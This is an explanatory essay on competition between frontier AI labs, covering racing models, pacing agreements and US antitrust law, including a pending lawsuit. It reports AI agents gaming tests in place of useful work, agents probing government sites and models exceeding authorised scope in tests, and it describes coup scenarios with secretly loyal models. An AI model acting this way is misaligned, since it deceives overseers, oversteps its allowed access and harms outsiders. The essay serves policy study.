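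An article in Lawfare disputes that last step. It argues that arriving first does not secure the market, because AI products show few network effects (a telephone, for example, becomes more useful as more people own one). Rivals also copy and reverse-engineer each advance, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. The article adds that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line.

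If they are right, a company that tests for three months loses three months of extra revenue but keeps its place in the market, so caution should cost less than the companies fear. However, when a lead is short-lived, a model earns most of its extra profit in its first few months, which are the months lost to testing.

Competition can make companies deploy risky technology too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy such a technology. When the first firm to deploy gains a lasting advantage, the firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. It can happen even when a single owner of both firms would have chosen the socially best date. But when a firm can learn from its rival's accidents, each may wait too long for the other to go first.

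### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that economists studying the AI race still cite. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

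A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *g*. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *g*, and its expected payoff from winning that way is about *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

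*s* − *g* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*.

So *g*/*e* is the most safety the leader can afford without provoking the runner-up. Since safety can't exceed 1,

leader's safety = min(1, *g*/*e*).

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by choosing safety just under 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2, but it gains nothing by doing so because letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with safety of just under 0.3, and that payoff would beat the 0.25 it would get by holding back. The leader therefore accepts the 60% risk because it would lose to a less careful rival if it were safer.

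Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it narrows the capability gap between the best team and the second best. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average gap with *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1). If µ and enmity are both 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the average gap from 0.17 to 0.08 and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

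Skimping on precautions leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for a team's expected payoff before it knows how capable it is. With three teams and the same values of µ and enmity, that payoff is 0.17. It would be 0.67 if all three took complete precautions. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma that the teams would want to escape even without counting the harm to outsiders, which the model leaves out.

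### What rivals know about each other

When Armstrong and his colleagues varied what the teams knew, the results surprised them. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, again with µ and enmity at 0.5.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
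| 3 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Competition between AI companies is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks with safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take such risks to stay ahead. Without this knowledge, teams have less reason to take them.

In this table, the risk is lower when every team knows everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, but the order can reverse. If enmity is 1 and µ is 2, so that skill matters more than recklessness, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's run no risk. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. Extra teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. If enmity is 0.5, µ is 6 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two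 teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to build a dangerous weapon. In the model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

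In these models, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, but real companies watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

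Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year and they run no risk. Both prefer this once racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year. They may still race at risks somewhat above that level, since a firm that slows down alone loses profits to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms always race when the risk is low, may either race or hold back together when it is intermediate, and that racing is not an equilibrium when it is high.

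Here, openness about unreleased capabilities makes restraint easier to maintain, the opposite of its effect in Armstrong's model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning restraint more attractive.

AI firms that would prefer to slow down together may still race if they trust each other too little. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind indicated that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. When trust is low enough, both firms race until there is a disaster. When trust is moderate, seeing a rival's decision sooner can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

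*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe need not deter anyone. If a catastrophe would ruin both rivals whoever caused it, each faces the same loss whether it moves first or lets the other do so, and the loss gives neither a reason to wait. Which conclusion holds depends on what a company expects its rival to do. Stopping removes the danger if the rival will see the decision and stop too, but not if the rival will go ahead anyway.

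*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to both sides. People who fell behind in a simulated race turned to unsafe development, and their general willingness to take risks explained little of their choices. But participants chose unsafe development less often when they personally stood to lose more by it, which is the incentive Sacks relies on. People in a simple game may behave differently from boards of directors with billions at stake.

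### The number of companies, and one company's restraint

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, which raises the risk. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each can expect to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Mergers can therefore improve welfare in some of the model's cases, as can a cautious public developer. This conflicts with the divided-power argument, which holds that having fewer owners is itself dangerous.

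*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing between labs affects the speed and risk of AI development. Its model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set every lab's spending on capability research at the level best for the labs as a group, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 4%.

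In this model, labs race partly because each considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and partly because each wants the commercial prize for finishing first. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. Each lab races harder when there are more of them. If every lab immediately published everything it learned, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, but actual open-source releases are delayed and incomplete.

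Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The model can't show that real labs race because of the prize, since Gan assumed they know about the 75% risk and then looked for something that would make them race anyway. Directors who thought the risk was small would race even if the contest were weak. When Gan lowered the risk at full speed to 25%, the share due to the contest fell to 44%.

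The model is more useful as a test of Sacks's advice to slow down without waiting for others. In the model, if one lab adopts the careful pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. A rule that made every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but didn't limit its speed would cut the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Results like these are part of the case for pacing agreements, which raise problems under antitrust law.

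### AI agents that neglect their work

Most firms that use AI don't train it. They give computing capacity to agents, and an agent may use some of it on something other than its job, such as cheating to pass a test instead of writing good software. The firm then loses output. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asked whether such losses are enough to keep agents on task.

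In his model, the agent cares about its firm's profit and about a score that is worthless to the owner. The owner knows this but can't dictate how the agent uses its capacity. As agents across the economy waste more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Each firm is too small to affect wages or this risk.

Market prices limit wasted AI capacity to some extent. When agents everywhere waste more of it, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives an agent that cares partly about profit a reason to return to useful work. But a growing risk of common loss weakens that reason, because the loss would wipe out profits without affecting the agent's score.

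The same economy can therefore settle into very different conditions, depending on what each agent expects the others to do. In one of Pinter's examples, agents might waste about 3% of their capacity and face a 14% chance of common loss, or waste about 87% and face a 99% chance.

Pinter then let owners choose how much capacity to buy. When all owners buy more, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable, and the agents waste more. That makes a common loss more likely, and the greater risk leads the agents to waste still more. Each owner ignores these effects because they would be negligible if he alone bought more. As long as the feedback isn't too strong, the private return on capacity is higher than the return to society, and owners buy too much. In Pinter's numerical example they buy 1 unit, although 0.86 would be best for human welfare.

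With two industries, the result can reverse. For example, one might make software and the other devices that buyers want to use with it. When the device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes scarce and its price rises. The software agents then have more to gain from useful work and waste less. In Pinter's example, agents waste 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. Adding a little capacity to the low-waste industry reduces total waste and raises welfare, so the market has bought too little capacity there. A charge on capacity in the high-waste industry raises welfare, but a charge in the low-waste industry lowers it.

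Pinter varied the agents' rewards in 27 ways, and the extra capacity raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, total waste did not fall, but the gain in output outweighed the added risk. The exception disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

Checking on the agents helps less than one might expect, because when every firm checks more, output and wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Pinter found a more reliable gain when firms moved a little money from buying capacity to checking how the agents used it.

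He also considered what happens when a few AI systems control the agents of many firms. A controller with a large share of the economy gives more weight to the common risk, because a loss would hit all the firms it serves. But it also factors in that wasting capacity lowers the wages those firms pay, which makes waste cheaper. Concentration can therefore increase or reduce waste.

The paper's case for market discipline is stronger than Sacks's, because a disobedient agent costs its owner money even if no customer complains and no victim sues. It applies less to a race between developers, since no firm in the model gains by releasing an AI before its rivals. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little waste and little added risk for now. He treats this as exploratory, and AI models' estimates of how often AI agents misbehave deserve little weight.

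### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest evidence of the year for a race to the bottom, because Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote a race to the top, yet it made one of its most demanding commitments depend on how close its rivals were. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would achieve little, and Gan's results support this, but every competitor in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same reason for not cooperating.

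The break-ins are also evidence against market discipline. They happened during testing, when customers had not yet bought a product that could fail and could not see the danger. Customers and courts could respond only after the agents had attacked outsiders.

Then both companies slowed some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and held back its largest planned training run until near the end of the month. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents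 Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

Both companies paused without waiting for a binding agreement, although their rivals were free to continue. Armstrong's model cannot explain this, because in it a leader that takes more care than its lead allows will lose. The pauses fit Fudenberg and Koh's models better, in which firms that see a serious shared danger may hold back. They also fit Sacks's claim that the companies had commercial reasons to become more careful. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies faced pressure from the public and politicians as well as customers, so it is hard to say how much the market contributed.

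The best evidence for Sacks's view is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts wants it to follow instructions, so on this point customers' interests matched everyone else's. The decision is weaker evidence about dangers that customers would not notice or pay to avoid, such as a model that reliably follows the instructions of a user who intends to harm somebody else.

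## Whether AI companies should compete or agree to slow down

Rivalry between AI companies keeps any one of them from controlling a powerful technology alone, but it also gives each of them a reason to hurry. Everyone might be safer if the leading companies made a pacing agreement, which would limit how fast they raise the capabilities of their models. But competitors would then be agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which is close to what a cartel does. The case for caution therefore conflicts here with the argument for dividing power. A pacing agreement may also be illegal in the United States.

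### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders hoped to stop one laboratory from controlling AGI by starting another. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory of the time, a year earlier. (The founders' emails became public through a lawsuit that Musk later brought against OpenAI.)

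By 2017 OpenAI, a non-profit, needed more money than donors would give, and the founders discussed adding a company that could sell shares. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, with most of the shares and, at first, control of the board. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," he wrote, meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman had the same fear, so they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in February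 2018.

Sutskever and Brockman had seen that a new laboratory would make it harder for the existing one to dominate, but that somebody would also have to restrain the people who ran the new one. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 tried to deal with another problem, that a race in the last stage before AGI might leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

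So far the companies have multiplied instead of combining. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and accepted a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days.

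No single company controls the technology, which is what the founders most wanted. Amodei has written that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But OpenAI's board could not remove its chief executive, and the founders' disagreements helped create more competitors in the race they had hoped to avoid. Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have become a dictatorship if the founders had not competed with it.

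### One project or several

Another way to end the race between the laboratories would be to merge them. Forethought, an Oxford research group, tentatively opposed this in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. The number of projects, the speed of the race and the concentration of power can each change without the others, but people who argue about merging often treat them as one thing.

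Merged laboratories no longer race each other, which is one reason mergers can improve welfare in Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model. But with all their chips and researchers in one place, they may move faster than any of them did alone, and a foreign government may respond by speeding up its own project. Forethought thought the overall effect on racing could go either way. It was also unsure whether a merger would make theft more or less likely. A single project has fewer places to guard and can get more help from the intelligence services, but it is also a more tempting target.

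The effect on power is clearer, because if a government runs the only project, the same few people may control the army, the police and the most capable AI in the country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe what such people could do. They could use AI systems that obey the head of the organisation to replace staff who might refuse an illegal order. A developer could secretly train a model to serve him, and that model could pass on its hidden loyalty to later models it helps build. Or a small group could keep the models best at cyberattacks, weapons design or strategy for itself.

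Having several AI projects helps most when one group tries to keep a capability to itself. If the head of one company has a model that can break into military networks, a rival's model can help defend those networks. Rivals can also help uncover hidden loyalties in AI models, provided that armies and ministries buy from more than one developer and use one company's models to inspect another's. Having several projects helps much less against a head of state who can give orders to every laboratory in the country.

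More projects also mean more people in a position to try to seize power. Suppose each project has a 4% chance of producing a serious attempt, and an attempt succeeds half the time if there is only one project. The risk of a successful seizure with one project is then 2%. With four projects, the chance of at least one attempt is about 15%, so four projects are safer than one only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success from 50% to below about 13%.

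At today's pace, companies a few months apart could probably keep each other in check, but they might not if AI sped up AI research. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. That might be a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. So a fast enough race can undo the protection that competition was supposed to provide, and a slower pace helps to keep power divided. For someone worried about dictatorship, this is the best argument for a pacing agreement, which slows the companies down but leaves them under separate owners.

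### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks for this kind of slowdown. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

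1. Each frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators, as some banks host government supervisors. Otherwise nobody could verify that a company was keeping a promise to go slower.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some forms of this are "legally challenging" and need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

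The law firm Holland & Knight has described how AI companies might coordinate. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain agreed safety certifications before developing it further. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Such coordination raises legal problems that hosting evaluators does not, because a company can host evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor.

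*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned from agreements between companies to legislation. It set out five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains in more detail.

- Frontier companies would assess the risks of a new model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
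- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
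- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gives no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own and had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would hold back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

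The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI reaches a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add twelve weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei asked for in September. Anthropic's wait is therefore more a trial of the method than a real slowdown, and Amodei himself calls it a first small step and an experiment.

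Other critics reject pacing and want a ban. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build such AI first. His reply depends on what China would do, which is a question about the race between states.

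### Objections to letting the companies decide

Sacks regards OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly that can slow down without an antitrust waiver. No law stops a company from improving its own product more slowly, and a company well ahead of its competitors has time to spare. On this view, a leader that will slow down only if its competitors must do the same is asking for protection from them. The argument would be stronger if the two companies had no other serious competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Rivals may also match only part of a leader's caution, as they do in Gan's model.

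An article in *The American Conservative* called the plan a cartel of incumbents. Safety rules can protect established firms. Suppose audits, evaluators and waiting periods cost each company $500 million a year. A company with $50 billion in sales would spend 1% of its revenue on them, while a newcomer with $1 billion in sales would spend half. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a growing one would then have to pay the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint in Freedom Bunker's report. He thinks the incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

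Writers at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly, oppose any exemption from antitrust law and want public supervision instead. An exemption lets private companies make a decision that affects everybody, and Congress may find the exemption hard to repeal. In 1945 it exempted insurers from much of antitrust law, and most of that exemption is still in force. The waiver Amodei wants is much smaller, covering only certain conversations about safety. But companies allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily start discussing its price.

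Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, argues that the industry should not police itself. Amodei now partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution" (quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that individual states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the law.

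Public supervision has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz doubts that audits would have much force, since a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little. He says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses. Le Pogam objects that Amodei has written at length about making AI trustworthy but nothing about making officials trustworthy, although they would have the power to shut down the industry. Forethought's work on coups gives that objection some weight, because a president with that power could create a single project for himself by shutting down every company but one. Officials may also be unwilling to supervise the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

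### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A court first needs to find an agreement. Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone, even if it hopes others will follow, and this is the legal basis for Sacks's advice. But a court can infer an agreement from what competitors said and did, even if they never met or signed anything.

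Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then probably fail. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal *per se*, even though better pay might well have improved the defence of the poor.

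Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, which compares their benefits and harms to competition. In the modern version, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendant then explains how the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

AI companies could not simply argue at this stage that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar defence in 1978. It had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering produces unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court answered that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that only Congress can decide otherwise. The AI companies would do better to argue that joint safety tests benefit competition because they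 make customers trust AI and buy more of it.

An ancillary restraint is a limit that is part of a larger legitimate project and reasonably necessary to it. Suppose two companies set up a joint laboratory to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, and agree not to release a model while the laboratory is testing it. The delay makes the test possible, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If the same companies have no joint project and just agree to wait six months, the restraint is naked and a court may apply the *per se* rule. Holland & Knight makes the same distinction between agreeing to slow down together and investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

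The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, protects part of such a project. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture also pay only actual damages if they lose a case, instead of triple damages. But the law does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement does, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information.

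In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under these guidelines, for example, the agencies would not normally challenge a research venture if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, leaving companies to rely on statutes and court decisions. Even the old guidelines would have offered little protection to an agreement among all the leading AI developers.

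Government involvement can make an agreement lawful, but informal approval is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity by tolerating the scheme. Companies may still jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is unclear whether slowing down AI would count as national defence.

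### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first test of these rules came on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They sued on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers in the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want an injunction and triple damages.

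The plaintiffs say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and their complaint uses no leaked documents or secret witnesses. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan explains that the plaintiffs use this sequence as evidence of intent. They argue that Amodei's call for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's statement shows they went ahead anyway.

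The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The law also distinguishes between lobbying for a rule and making one privately. The plaintiffs' position is close to that of Karpf and the Open Markets Institute, even though they are suing over the value of their subscriptions.

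The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Several executives praising the same essay could be expressing an opinion, and companies can work together for weeks on safety tests without promising to delay anything. In July, according to Tom's Hardware, the leading laboratories signed a statement that there was "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs treat this as the start of the coordination, but it also gives a reason why no company had slowed down. Google's four releases in the autumn are evidence against an agreement, although Google could have been breaking one, as cartel members sometimes do.

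Proving harm may be harder. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, so they need to show which improvements they would otherwise have had. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the agreements. If the *Buist* plaintiffs did prove harm, the damages could be large. With 30 million subscribers paying 240 dollars a year, a 5% loss of value would come to 360 million dollars, which the court would triple to more than a billion.

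The case has not yet reached these questions, as far as published reports show. SpaceXAI tried to have the claims against it separated from the rest and sent to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

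Four days earlier, several non-profits had sued the same companies and Meta in a California state court for the opposite reason, asking the court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). A company could in theory lose both cases, one for slowing down with its competitors and the other for failing to stop on its own.

### Carmakers that agreed not to exceed the rules

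In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for restricting competition in clean technology. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss the equipment. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank and how far a car should travel between refills, and they assured each other that none of them would clean its exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

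This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel for restricting technical development alone, without price fixing. The Commission objected to the companies' agreement not to compete by doing better than the legal minimum, but had no objection to their lawful cooperation, such as standardising the nozzle for filling the tank.

Plaintiffs could cite this case against an AI pacing agreement, since both involve competitors who hold back a technology. However, the carmakers held back a safeguard for people who breathed the exhaust, while AI companies would be holding back capabilities that endanger outsiders. A washing machine case is closer to what Amodei wants. Around 2000 the Commission approved an agreement by manufacturers to stop making and importing the least efficient machines, partly because the reduced pollution would benefit everyone. European law can therefore allow competitors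 to agree on a minimum standard if the public gains enough.

The carmakers' case is most useful as a warning that companies can use common safety standards to avoid competing on safety. If AI companies agree that every model must pass ten tests, they may also tacitly agree not to run an eleventh, because doing so would embarrass the others. The agreement would then limit safety as well as capability, and end the race to the top that Amodei wants. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of something similar, using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. A pacing agreement should therefore allow any member to be more careful than the others, and evaluators should publish their findings, so that customers and recruits can still reward the company that does better.

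### Two leaders wait while a third catches up

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Releasing either model now would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each month of safety research cuts that chance by one percentage point. A and B would like to wait six months, but company C is only four months behind. The options below count only the risk from the first release.

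| What the companies do | First release | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A and B race | Now | 10% |
| A and B release when C is one month behind | Month 3 | 7% |
| A and B wait; C uses their safety research | Month 4 | 6% |
| A and B wait; C ignores their safety research | Month 4 | 10% |
| A rule makes all three wait | Month 6 | 4% |

Whether A and B should let C go first depends on how careful they expect C to be. Waiting is better than releasing in month 3 only if they think C is at least 75% likely to use their research. They can make this more likely by publishing the research, and antitrust law is less restrictive of shared safety research than of a shared timetable.

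A private agreement between A and B is the most open to legal challenge, because competitors would be promising to hold back a product without a joint project that needs the delay. The clause that would end the delay when C came close makes sense for safety, because it stops a careless company from taking the lead. But a court could see it as proof that A and B would wait only while no competitor pressured them to release, which is how a cartel behaves.

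A and B could instead decide separately to wait. If A announces that it will wait and B then chooses to do the same, neither has broken Section 1, although the FTC could treat an announcement aimed at B as an invitation to collude. Either company could change its mind the next day, but Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such restraint can hold if both see the danger as large. It may gain a few months, though it would not restrain C.

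The government could solve A and B's legal problem by sponsoring the agreement and giving them immunity, and supervisors could check that they discussed only safety. If C stayed out, though, it would still release in month 4, and A and B would lose their lead to it. Merging all three companies would bring C under control, but a single owner would then control the most dangerous capability any of them had.

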